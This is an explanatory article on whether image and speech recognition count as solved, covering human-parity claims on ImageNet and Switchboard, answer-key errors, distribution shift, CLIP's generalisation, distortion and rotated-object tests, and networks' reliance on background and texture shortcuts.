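# Image and Speech Recognition as Unsolved Problems: What the Remaining Failures Show About Learned Concepts

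## When would image or speech recognition count as solved?

Image recognition means using a machine to identify what a picture shows, whether by naming the main object or by describing the scene in a sentence. Speech recognition means using a machine to turn recorded speech into written words. Since the early 2010s, the leading systems for both have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers (weights) that a training procedure sets from examples. On many standard tests these systems now make no more errors than people do, but they fail on some inputs that people handle easily. What those failures show depends on how the systems work, who decides what counts as an error, and what "solved" means.

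### From pixels to class probabilities

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each position (pixel) in a greyscale image has a value from 0 for black to 255 for white, and each pixel in a colour image has three such values, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual input size, therefore contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

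An image classifier maps those numbers to one probability for each class on a fixed list. It works in layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers that reach it and passes every sum through a simple non-linear function, the commonest of which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. In the networks of the 2010s the first layer mostly came to respond to edges and patches of texture, and later layers combined those responses over larger areas of the picture. The last layer produces one score z per class, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

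p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cow", the probabilities are about 66, 24 and 10 percent. Training compares such probabilities with the correct label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that label's probability. For ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that the field long used to measure its progress, training does this over about 1.2 million labelled pictures.

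A classifier for cats, dogs and cows will also label a teapot as one of the three, because its probabilities must add up to one across those labels. Training also reinforces the use of any pixel pattern that raises the probability of the correct label, whether or not a person would use that pattern.

### From a picture to a sentence

A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a written question, and answers in text. Most such models have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The encoder's layers then adjust each vector based on the other squares. A small connecting network converts the vectors into the format that the decoder uses for pieces of words. The decoder is a language model. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of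 text, selects one, adds it to the answer and repeats the process.

p(next piece | image, question, answer so far)

The image is only one of the three things this probability depends on. A decoder trained extensively on text would give "umbrella" a high probability after the words "a woman in the rain holding an", even without a picture. This expectation about which words come next, regardless of what the image or sound contains, is the language prior. It helps when the picture is blurred, but it also means that a correct answer alone doesn't prove that the model got it from the picture.

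### From a waveform to words

A microphone records air pressure as a sequence of samples, 8,000 a second for ordinary telephone speech. Most recognisers first convert these samples into a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes a recogniser built at Microsoft that took a 25-millisecond slice every 10 milliseconds and measured 40 frequency bands in it, turning one second of speech into 100 columns of 40 numbers. Recognising speech from a spectrogram resembles image recognition, and the Microsoft team used network designs from that field.

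Recognisers of that generation modelled sound and language separately. An acoustic model estimated how well each stretch of the spectrogram matched each of several thousand fragments of speech sounds, a dictionary linked sounds to some 30,000 words, and a language model estimated how likely each sequence of words was. The system then searched for the words w that made P(w) × P(a | w) largest, where a is the sound. P(w) is the language prior in its simplest form. Using the same acoustic model throughout, Xiong and colleagues cut errors on their main test from 8.6 to 6.6 percent by improving the language models alone. Many current recognisers combine all these parts in a single network, where an encoder processes the spectrogram and a decoder writes the text piece by piece, much as in a vision-language model.

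The usual measure of the result is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the machine's transcript with a reference transcript, using as few corrections as possible, and computes:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

If someone says "delete the draft" and the transcript reads "delete all the draft", the error rate is 33 percent, because there is one insertion in three spoken words. "Delete that draft" contains one substitution and also scores 33 percent, though anyone who acted on it would probably do what the speaker wanted. The rate can exceed 100 percent because inserted words count as errors but don't add to the number of spoken words the errors are divided by. "Stop" transcribed as "stop it now" scores 200 percent. In *Is AI at human parity yet?*, Beaver (2022) criticizes the measure for giving all words the same value. A system with an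 error rate of 1 percent can still fail its users if its errors fall on the words that matter for the task, and one with a rate of 15 percent can serve them well.

### Where the right answer comes from

Every error rate is measured against an answer key written by people. For speech, the key is a transcript by one or more listeners, and for images it is a label that annotators settled on. No instrument could show that all of these people were wrong.

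ImageNet's answer key has been checked the most closely. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 pictures in its validation set, which researchers use for testing, with seven trained annotators and suggestions from several models. They judged about 12 percent of the original labels wrong. A third of the pictures contained objects from more than one class, and 3.8 percent contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The original labels had typically come from the search queries that retrieved the pictures. The annotators also faced questions that closer inspection could not answer, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. They first tried to label every visible object, but gave up because some objects were a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings, which made the key depend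 on how hard each annotator looked.

Errors in the answer key limit what a test can measure. Excluding the pictures with no valid class, about 8.6 percent of the old labels are wrong by the new key, so an observer who named everything correctly could score at most 91.4 percent against the old labels. EVA-02, the strongest classifier in the comparison, scored 91.33. By the new key, its accuracy was about 97 percent where the two keys agreed and between 30 and 36 percent where they did not. To reach its score against the old labels, it must have given the old label on about a third or more of the disputed pictures. Some of those may be errors in the new key, since its makers were not experts on wildlife and the models' suggestions may have swayed them. But it is more likely that EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, learned some of the habits of ImageNet's labellers along with the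 objects. GPT-5.4, a general vision-language model, gained five points from the change of key, while EVA-02 gained almost nothing.

Human transcribers also disagree about speech. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which transcripts of telephone conversations differed by 4.1 to 4.5 percent even when the transcribers took extreme care, and by 9.6 percent when they worked quickly. On such audio, a machine's advantage of half a percentage point may come from the reference transcript as easily as from better recognition. Where competent listeners or viewers still disagree, there is no single correct answer to score the machine against.

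### The claims of human parity

In this literature, "human parity" means that a system matches a measured human score on one particular test. The best-known claims date from 2015 to 2017, and each depends heavily on which people took the test.

The human error rates for ImageNet come from two people. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a web page that showed each annotator a test picture beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each class. The annotator chose five classes, and the answer counted as right if the correct label was among them, the same "top-5" rule used to score the machines. One annotator practised on 500 pictures, labelled 1,500 at about one a minute, and made 5.1 percent errors. The other practised on 100, labelled 258, and made 12.0 percent. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors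 came from not noticing that the right class was on the list. The first annotator's most common error was confusing similar kinds of animal, and the test included more than 120 breeds of dog. About a fifth of the errors made by GoogLeNet, the best network of 2014, involved very small or thin objects, which caused none of the human errors. Others involved photo filters, drawings and plush toys.

The following year He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported an error rate of 4.94 percent, which they described as the first result to surpass human-level performance on this test. The human level was the first annotator's 5.1 percent. The gap amounts to two or three pictures in 1,500, while the sampling error on a score from 1,500 pictures is about one percentage point either way, so the figures support little more than a tie with one diligent person. He, Zhang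 and colleagues wrote that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people find trivial to recognise. They attributed part of the machine's advantage to fine distinctions of species and breed, which most people never learn.

The speech claims concern two sets of recorded American telephone calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. A commercial vendor transcribed audio for Microsoft every week, with one person typing and a second correcting. One week, Xiong and colleagues included the test recordings without comment. The vendor's staff had error rates of 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome, compared with 5.8 and 11.0 percent for the machine.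 The team described the human figure as the error rate of a trained professional in routine production, and the later journal version, retitled *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, specifies "commercial bulk transcription".

Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM (2017) doubted the baseline and measured it again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. They hired three transcribers with good records, who listened to the audio three or four times, and a fourth, senior transcriber, who checked their work.

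| | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
|---|---|---|
| Routine vendor transcription, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Best of three careful transcribers, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's recogniser, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's recogniser, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

By the stricter baseline, neither machine had reached parity on Switchboard, and Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". Using the best of three transcribers is demanding, though the other two had error rates of 5.2 and 5.6 percent on Switchboard after checking. Later in 2017, Microsoft announced that its system had also reached 5.1 percent on Switchboard. The project's web page, *Human Parity in Speech Recognition*, calls the goal a moving target and lists remaining problems with talk between people who know each other, meetings with several speakers, and noisy or distant microphones.

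### When the inputs change

Saon and colleagues attributed the machine's greater difficulty with CallHome to its training data. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, 36 also appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. IBM's training audio included about 1,960 hours of Switchboard-style calls and 15 hours of CallHome. From Switchboard to CallHome, the machine's error rate rose by 87 percent and the best transcriber's by 33 percent. Some of the machine's increase occurred because informal talk is harder for everyone, and the error rate of the vendor's hurried transcribers rose about as much as the machine's. Compared with careful transcribers, though, the machine's error rate rose much more than the difficulty of the material would explain.

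This situation is generally called distribution shift. For an input x with right answer y, p(x) describes how often x turns up, and p(y | x) describes which answer is right for x (as a probability, because annotators sometimes disagree). Under distribution shift, p(x) changes between training and use while p(y | x) stays fixed. For example, a cousin's mumbled "yeah" is the same word as a stranger's clear one, and only its frequency in the data has changed. If annotators decide that toy guns now count as guns, p(y | x) changes, and a system that keeps giving the old answer has not failed in the same way.

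Shift matters because a test score is an average over p(x):

average error = Σ_x p(x) × error(x)

A speech recogniser might get 5 percent of words wrong in quiet rooms and 30 percent wrong in noisy ones. The same recogniser would have an error rate of 6.25 percent on a test with 95 percent quiet recordings and 17.5 percent on an even mixture. Training lowers the average error over the training data, so errors that are rare there have little effect on training, and inputs that never occur there have none. Researchers call inputs unlike those in the training data out-of-distribution.

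### Three senses of "solved"

The formula also separates three standards that people tend to conflate when they call recognition "solved". The first is accuracy on familiar inputs, meaning a low average error when the test data follow the same p(x) as the training data. The ImageNet and Switchboard results are claims about this kind of accuracy, and they have held up on many tests. This standard may be enough for sorting a photo library.

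A stricter standard is that the machine does about as well as people in every condition people can handle. An average score on one test cannot establish this, because good results on common inputs can hide bad results on rare ones. Machines and people have to be compared separately in each condition, including sketches, odd angles, bad phone lines and unfamiliar accents. The machine does not have to be perfect, since a recording that no listener can follow does not count against it. Most users have this standard in mind. Beaver describes colleagues who were surprised by the poor transcripts of their video calls after years of publicity about parity with humans, and their complaint still has some basis for accented, noisy and overlapping speech.

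The strictest standard requires correct answers even on inputs chosen to cause failure. A single error within the permitted range of changes is enough to fail, however high the system's average accuracy. The usual test uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and on purpose so that a system misclassifies them while people still classify them correctly. Anyone who relies on a recogniser that others have a motive to fool needs it to meet this standard. A system can meet the first two standards and still fall far short of this one, because such inputs may be so rare that no ordinary test would contain one.

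### Three ways for a concept to match

Error rates show what a system gets wrong but not what it has learned. A *learned concept* is whatever inside a trained system makes it treat some inputs as instances of one kind, such as "cat" or the word "stop". The term leaves open whether the system understands anything. A learned concept can match a human one in three ways.

A system's learned concept can cover the same cases as the human one, so that the system applies "cat" to exactly the inputs that people do. Accuracy tests measure this directly, but only for the inputs they contain, and only to the extent that people agree on the labels.

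Agreement between a system and people can mean that both use the same features to apply a concept. Two observers might agree about every cat in a collection while one goes by body shape and the other by the texture of the fur. As long as shape and fur go together, no accuracy score will distinguish the observers. A picture with one feature but not the other, such as a hairless cat or a cat-shaped cushion, might reveal the difference.

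A learned concept can also match a human one in how close it is to other concepts. People place cats closer to dogs than to lorries. A classifier could label all three perfectly and still arrange them differently inside, and we could not tell from its accuracy. Its lower-ranked guesses give a first hint of the arrangement. When the network of He and colleagues correctly identified a photograph of a coucal, a bird of the cuckoo family, its other guesses were also birds, which is roughly what a person who knew the names would have guessed.

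A system can match people in one respect but not in others. A system that identifies cats by their fur may fail on a hairless cat, yet still place "cat" close to "dog", as people do. A system that uses the same features as people may still count a toy gun as a gun, as some people would.

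## What do image systems still get wrong in photographs, ordinary and altered?

Image classifiers now make few errors on ordinary photographs of familiar things, and when researchers inspected those errors, they found that many were mistakes in the test's labels. Results on altered photographs are more mixed. The best networks trained on pictures from the web handle blur, drawings and even some strange distortions well, but most of the networks that researchers tested in 2024 did badly on everyday objects seen from odd angles. These results are mainly evidence about whether learned concepts cover the same cases as human ones.

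### The last errors on ImageNet

By 2020 the best classifiers agreed with ImageNet's labels on about 88 percent of the validation pictures. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues asked whether further gains still meant better recognition. They gathered candidate labels from a varied set of networks. Where any network disagreed with the original label, five crowd workers judged whether each candidate was present in the picture. Against the new labels, the original ones scored 90.0 percent, and two networks, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored just over 90.5 percent. When one of these networks disagreed with the original label, people now preferred the network's label more often than not.

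Part of the progress probably came from networks learning which kinds of photograph ImageNet's makers filed under each name. More than three quarters of the pictures that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, each of which is an ImageNet class of its own. A system that recognised everything in the pictures filed under "desktop computer" and named one object at random would match the official label about 30 percent of the time. The network Noisy Student matched it 71 percent of the time, although nothing visible in such pictures makes "desktop computer" a better answer than "monitor".

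In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed the remaining errors by hand. Their main classifier, a Google network with three billion weights, had made 676 apparent errors on about 20,000 validation pictures for which earlier researchers had collected several acceptable labels per picture. In one, the network had labelled a yellow car a taxi, though only the colour suggested it was one. The five reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found the same model of car. They struck out 298 of the 676 errors because the network was right, the case was unclear or the original label was wrong. The disputed cases include the unbaked bagel of the title, which ImageNet labels "dough".

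Of the 378 remaining errors, 64 percent were confusions between similar classes, such as the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees, both large white dogs. Another 14 percent involved something outside the 1,000 classes that resembled one of them, like a chinchilla that the network labelled a hamster. In a further 14 percent, the network seemed to have inferred an absent object from the surroundings, for instance a desktop computer on a desk with only a screen and a mouse. The other 8 percent involved unusual members of a class. The panel rated 155 of the errors, about 40 percent, as "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. These made up less than 1 percent of the pictures in the set. They followed no clear pattern, and even the most frequent confusions between two classes occurred only five times each.

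On 1,000 of the pictures, Vasudevan and colleagues could compare the networks with the best human labeller from an earlier study. The person labelled 97.4 percent acceptably, Vasudevan's network 97.8 percent, and a stronger network, Greedy Soups, 98.6 percent. The person was furthest behind the networks on animals and other organisms, with 95.4 percent, but scored slightly higher than Greedy Soups on objects, with 99.0 percent against 98.8. As in the comparisons of 2014 and 2015, the networks' advantage came from recognising species and breeds.

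The panel reviewed only answers that did not match the key, so the audit missed faulty labels that the network had repeated. In the later relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, EVA-02 repeated the old label on a large share of the disputed pictures, which suggests that this happens often enough to matter. Vasudevan and colleagues also found 797 validation pictures that appear pixel for pixel in the training set, each with a different label there.

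### Saying what is going on

Naming one object from a list leaves out most of what people see in a photograph. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, tested descriptions of whole scenes instead. They used 100 pictures from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and 100 film stills that research assistants had picked because understanding them takes some reasoning about how people behave. Twenty crowd workers described each picture, 50 others voted on the descriptions, and the winner became the reference. Nine models, released between 2017 and 2025, then described each picture in one sentence. A language model converted every description into a vector, and the score was the cosine similarity between that vector and the reference's, which is higher when the two descriptions are closer in meaning.

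On the everyday photographs, the four older models did about as well as the human descriptions with the fewest votes, and on the film stills they did worse. For a still of a nurse chuckling as she vaccinates a boy, who laughs and yelps, the 2017 model produced "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." The five newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the best-ranked human descriptions on both sets. They also came close to human level on 100 other photographs that the researchers kept offline, so familiarity with the films is not a good explanation for their results.

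Murlidaran and Eckstein sorted the errors into five types. Four concern objects:

- The model misses an object that matters to the scene.
- It misnames an object, as when an early Gemini model took a wall lamp for a second gun.
- It can name the object when asked but leaves it out of the description.
- It hallucinates an object, which in this study means something that is neither in the picture nor a misreading of anything there.

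All four had almost disappeared in the newer models, but the fifth type, a difference in which part of the picture matters, had not. The researchers covered a third of each picture at a time and measured how much the descriptions changed. In some pictures, the region that mattered most to a model's description was not the one that mattered most to people's. Each comparison rests on only three masked versions, so individual cases are unreliable. These mismatches also went with the smallest loss of quality. Across all nine models, the average similarity to the reference was 0.71 for descriptions without errors, 0.56 where the regions differed, and about 0.4 where a model had missed, misnamed or invented an object.

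The newer models made almost no errors, but the task was forgiving. Their instructions told them to leave out objects that did not help explain the scene, so a model could avoid an error by not mentioning a doubtful object. An object counted as missed only if the human reference mentioned it. Murlidaran and Eckstein compared their similarity score with human ratings only for descriptions by three of the older models. They also cite other work in which such models still have trouble with orientation, counting and spatial relations.

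A one-sentence description also seldom requires fine distinctions. When Volkov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on ImageNet's classes with their corrected labels, its answer was acceptable for 77.6 percent of the pictures, compared with 91.4 percent for EVA-02. Much of that gap probably comes from the fine distinctions that ImageNet's classes require, such as naming a dog's breed, where a description can just say "dog."

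### New tests for old classes

To measure the effect of distribution shift, researchers built further test sets that kept ImageNet's classes and changed something else.

ImageNetV2 was built to match ImageNet, using new photographs collected by the same procedure, but accuracy still fell by 12 percent, as Beyer and colleagues recount. Other researchers later attributed the fall to a statistical bias that the replication had accidentally introduced. Improvements on the old photographs carried over fully to the new ones, so the ranking of networks remained sound even though their accuracy was lower. When Vasudevan and colleagues examined 100 of their network's apparent errors on ImageNetV2, they judged that 47 were not errors. The other 53 were a similar mix of types to the errors on ImageNet.

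The photographs in ObjectNet show objects in unusual positions and from unusual camera angles. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet pictures damaged by noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, count 75 such corruptions. The original labels still apply to the damaged pictures, but many networks that did well on the clean ones did poorly on them. Comparable shifts are routine in medicine. Gupta and Passerone note that medical images vary with the patients, the imaging protocol and the equipment.

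ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs that its makers called natural adversarial examples. They chose photographs that were difficult for ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, so a low score by that network or a close relative results from the selection. Scores of networks with different training are more informative because they indicate whether the difficulty lies in the photographs or in weaknesses shared by one family of networks.

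These test sets also contain labeling errors. Volkov and colleagues took the pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, a later relative of the CLIP model described below, gave the same answer. That answer differed from the corrected labels 4.7 percent of the time on ImageNet and from the official labels 11.2 percent of the time on ImageNetV2. If the two models share wrong answers equally often on both sets, the excess on ImageNetV2 must come from bad labels, at least 436 among its 10,000 pictures. The same calculation gives 433 of 7,500 for ImageNet-A, but the assumption is doubtful there, because pictures chosen because one network got them wrong may well lead two others to the same wrong answer. The calculation would count those shared errors as bad labels.

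### Had CLIP seen it all before?

Networks trained on web data lost much less accuracy on several of these tests. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures moves the vectors of a picture and its own caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, a user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's. CLIP needs no ImageNet labels for this. It did worse than ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet's own validation set but better on sketches and on renditions such as paintings and sculptures.

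CLIP may have learned concepts that extend further, or its training data may simply have included many sketches and sculptures, so that tests that were out-of-distribution for ImageNet-trained networks resembled what CLIP was trained on. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found some support for the second explanation. LAION-400M, the open web collection on which researchers train public versions of CLIP, contained near-duplicates of 3.1 percent of the pictures in a standard sketch test, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04 percent. CLIP correctly classified 69 percent of the test sketches that had a near-duplicate in LAION and 35 percent of those that had nothing similar there.

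That correlation does not settle the matter, since a sketch unlike anything on the web may just be a strange sketch. So the team retrained CLIP on less data. Let s(t, x) be the similarity of a test picture t to a training picture x, measured as the cosine similarity of their vectors. For each test picture they computed the similarity of its closest match in ImageNet's training set,

s*(t) = max s(t, x), over all x in ImageNet's training set

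and deleted from LAION every picture x with s(t, x) > s*(t). After this, the test pictures were no closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's. If CLIP's advantage had come mainly from near-copies, it should have mostly vanished. Accuracy dropped on some tests but stayed high overall.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a follow-up that shares several authors, reported a less favourable result. The researchers sorted web pictures by style to assemble about 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions. They trained CLIP on the photographs alone and compared it with CLIP trained on an equally large sample of ordinary web data, an estimated 8 to 14 percent of which was renditions. The CLIP trained only on photographs was much less accurate on renditions at every scale they tried.

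The two experiments are compatible because they removed different things. In 2023 the team deleted only the pictures closest to each test sketch, leaving many other drawings in the training data. In 2024 they removed drawings as a whole category. CLIP evidently does not need near-copies of the test pictures in its training data, but it does need drawings. With them, its concept of "cat" extends to cats drawn in unfamiliar ways. Much of what had looked like better generalisation therefore came from a wider training distribution.

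Image models still have some trouble with renditions in 2026. Volkov and colleagues marked the toys, drawings and other stylised objects in ImageNet, and all ten models they compared were less accurate on these than on single-label pictures in general. Accuracy fell by 9.8 percentage points for EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier, 4.2 for EVA-02 and 2.3 for GPT-5.4. With only 410 such pictures, GPT-5.4's drop could be due to chance, but EfficientNetV2's is very unlikely to be. Volkov and colleagues suggest that learning from language helps with stylised objects. This explanation fits the result for GPT-5.4 better than those for the SigLIP models, which learn from captions as CLIP does but had drops about as large as EVA-02's.

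### Distortions that the web does not contain

If the training data of web-trained networks already includes blur and snow, a test of generalisation needs distortions that the data lacks. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found LAION pictures with the kinds of damage that ImageNet-C adds, and noted that scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off. They designed six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, that should almost never occur online. As a check, they measured how far the feature statistics of each test set were from those of LAION. The distance was about 70 for the new pictures and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

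The researchers grouped 285 of ImageNet's classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, chair and tool, so that people could take the test without learning 1,000 names. They distorted 273 pictures per class to make more than 130,000 test pictures. They ran 58 vision models on the test, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of it. Nineteen students also did 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons, and earned a bonus for good results.

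The table compares the best person with the best model for each distortion. It also gives the accuracy of one large web-trained network before and after extra training on the same distortions.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Best model against best person | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | About level | 45.2% | 80.6% |
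| Glitched | Displaces horizontal strips and shifts the colour channels | About level | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as bent vertical strokes | About level, people ahead at the greatest strength | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over it | Model far ahead | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars | Model far ahead | 64.4% | 89.8% |
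| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | Model far ahead | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The extra training showed that the distortions, even the stickers, had left enough information for recognition. Li and colleagues trained the network further on some 336,000 distorted pictures from ImageNet's training set, and its accuracy rose on every distortion while staying above 99 percent on undistorted pictures. The researchers think the retrained network probably relied on features people would not use, so the last column measures what a machine can extract after practice, not what a person ought to see.

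A few years earlier, people had beaten networks by a wide margin on unfamiliar distortions. On this test, the best networks matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions without being trained on them. The result is more striking because the researchers had dropped simpler distortions that current models already handled well. Still, the networks varied widely. People did better than most networks on the mosaic and glitched pictures, and GPT-4o and Gemini also had trouble with the test.

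For each condition, the study compares the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people, and the larger pool is more likely to contain an exceptional performer. The students had 2.5 seconds per picture and two short practice blocks, and some might have recognised more of the half-covered objects if they had had longer to look. Even when their scores were equal, people and models tended to fail on different pictures. The result supports only the claim that, under brief viewing, the best networks still recognise broad classes like "bird" in strangely damaged pictures about as well as people do.

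### Ordinary objects at odd angles

Most of these distortions damage the surface of a picture but leave the object in its usual position, whereas turning the object over changes its outline and leaves the surface intact. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 3D computer models of 51 everyday objects, each upright and in 180 random rotations, without a background. They selected the test pictures using EfficientNet, the open network that had done best on unusual poses in earlier work. For most objects, they kept one rotated view that EfficientNet recognised and one that it got wrong. With the upright views, the test set had 147 pictures.

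The task was to choose between two names for each picture. On upright objects, four of the five image classifiers got all of them right, the fifth missed one, and people scored 98.0 percent. On rotated objects, people scored 98.9 percent, while the best classifier, SWAG, scored 70.1 percent. Since guessing gives 50 percent, SWAG's score is equivalent to recognising about 40 percent of the objects and guessing the rest.

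The selection of views was unfair to the networks, as Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge. About half of the rotated views had fooled EfficientNet, and for those the wrong option was EfficientNet's own answer, which similar networks might also choose. On the views that EfficientNet had recognised, SWAG scored 82 percent and people nearly 100, so the bias explains only part of the gap. In earlier work, EfficientNet had failed on 14.5 percent of random poses, so such failures are not limited to a few unusual angles.

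People needed time to recognise rotated objects well. In another part of the experiment, 12 observers saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and 12 others saw it for 150. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed immediately, which cuts short any further processing. Their accuracy on rotated objects fell towards the level of the networks. A glimpse gives people less information about any picture, but the time limit reduced accuracy much less for upright objects, so the rotation itself must have required the extra time. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people carry out additional mental steps when an object is in an odd pose, though it is not known what these steps are. The classifiers they tested process every picture in a single pass from the first layer to the last, however difficult it is.

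With no time limit, people took 2.0 seconds on average to answer, less than the 2.5 seconds Li and colleagues allowed for each distorted picture. This makes it less likely that the 2.5-second limit alone explains why people did worse than the best models on those pictures. It still could, because people in the untimed test only had to choose between two names on the screen, which is quicker than finding one class among 16.

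Among the vision-language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost accuracy on rotated objects much as the classifiers did, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 percent, almost as high as people with unlimited time. Gupta and Passerone's worry about shifts in viewpoint and sensor conditions is still reasonable for the classifiers in cameras and vehicles, but Gemini's score shows that at least one trained system could already handle odd poses in 2024. Google has published little about how Gemini works, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it had seen more objects from more angles or did something closer to what people do with the extra time.

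## Which features of a picture do these systems go by?

Researchers find out which features a system responds to by testing it on pictures that separate features normally found together. Since 2018, these tests have shown networks relying on backgrounds, surface texture and written words where people rely on the object. Researchers now dispute some of these findings, and newer systems respond more like people on several of the tests.

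### Why training rewards any feature that predicts the label

Training adjusts a classifier to lower a number called the loss. For one picture, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. It does not depend on why a feature predicts the label.

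Suppose that half of the training pictures show cows and half show other animals. A detector for pasture in the background gives the right answer on 95 of 100 pictures, because most of the cows stand on grass and most of the other animals do not. A detector for the shape of a cow is right on 90. A classifier that uses only one detector does best when its stated probability equals that detector's success rate, and its average loss is then:

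background only: −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

shape only: −(0.90 ln 0.90 + 0.10 ln 0.10) ≈ 0.33

The background detector has a lower loss than the shape detector. A network can also use both, which lowers the loss to about 0.12 if their errors are independent. The best combination gives the background a weight of ln(95/5) ≈ 2.9 and shape a weight of ln(90/10) ≈ 2.2. Because the background has the larger weight, the combined classifier follows the background detector whenever the two disagree. On beach pictures, the shape detector still gets 90 of 100 right, but the background detector gets only 5 right, and so does the combined classifier.

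Researchers call the pasture a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. Whether a shortcut works better than other features depends on the data. If beach pictures made up more than about 6 percent of the training set, the background detector's success rate would fall below 90 percent and shape would be the better single feature. The same reasoning applies to texture, colour, printed words and even patterns too faint for people to notice, which matter for adversarial examples.

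### Animals in front of new backgrounds

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-tagging service. The service labeled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach", and in one case "mammal", but not "cow".

For a controlled measurement, the researchers used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat. They trained a network on pictures from ten cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days by the same cameras and on pictures from nine new cameras in the same region. It misclassified 19 percent of the animals at the familiar cameras and 41 percent at the new ones.

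Background explains only part of that gap. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal and trained again, the error rates fell to 8 percent at familiar cameras and 20 percent at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new cameras was still more than double. The boxes still contain some background, and the cameras also differ in lighting and viewing angle. The improvement also has causes other than removing background, because cropping enlarges the animal and removes the need to locate it.

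One object can mislead a network about another by changing its context. Yuille and Liu (2019), in The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, describe an example in which researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle. A network then classified the monkey as a human and the guitar as a bird, presumably because people hold guitars more often than monkeys do and jungles contain more birds than guitars. People also use context, as ImageNet's annotators did to identify tiny objects, but the monkey was in plain view.

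### A cat with the skin of an elephant

An object's own features can also point to different classes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the dominant image networks of the 2010s, which apply the same small filters all over a picture. They combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 of textures, such as elephant skin filling the frame. They used style transfer, which keeps the contours of one picture but gives it the surface patterns of another. One of the 1,280 cue-conflict pictures has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a CNN, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 percent, and no cat appeared among its top three guesses.

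People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The measure, called shape bias, leaves out answers that match neither cue:

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

People scored 95.9 percent. Among the networks, AlexNet scored 42.9, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2.

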